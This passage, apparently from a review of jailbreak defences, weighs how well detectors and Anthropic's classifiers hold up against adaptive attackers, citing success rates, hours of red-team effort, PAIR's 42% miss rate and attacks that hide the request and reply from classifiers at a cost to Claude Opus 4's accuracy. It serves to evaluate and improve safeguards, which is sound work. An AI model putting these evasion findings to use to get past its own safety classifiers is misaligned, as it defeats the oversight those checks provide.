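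Their results give this some support. Attackers who knew every detail of the new detector succeeded on 7% of requests, after searching about 13 times as long as they had needed against JBShield. But the test allowed them only 600 search steps per request and covered one kind of attack on one model. An attacker could also use PAIR, since the detector already misses 42% of PAIR's prompts.

A defence that lets some attacks through can still be useful if it makes them hard enough to find. Anthropic's previous classifiers checked prompts and replies separately. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all the target questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each by their own estimate. When a single classifier read the reply together with the prompt, they found one, which took 100 hours. The effort required depends heavily on who is attacking. Against the later two-stage system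 without probes, testers in Anthropic's bounty programme found no jailbreak that got detailed answers to every question, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Evading a defence can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues used difficult science questions to test two attacks that hide both the request and the reply from the classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without the disguise, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may end up with unreliable instructions. Since accuracy differed between the two attacks, a better disguise might preserve more of the model's ability.
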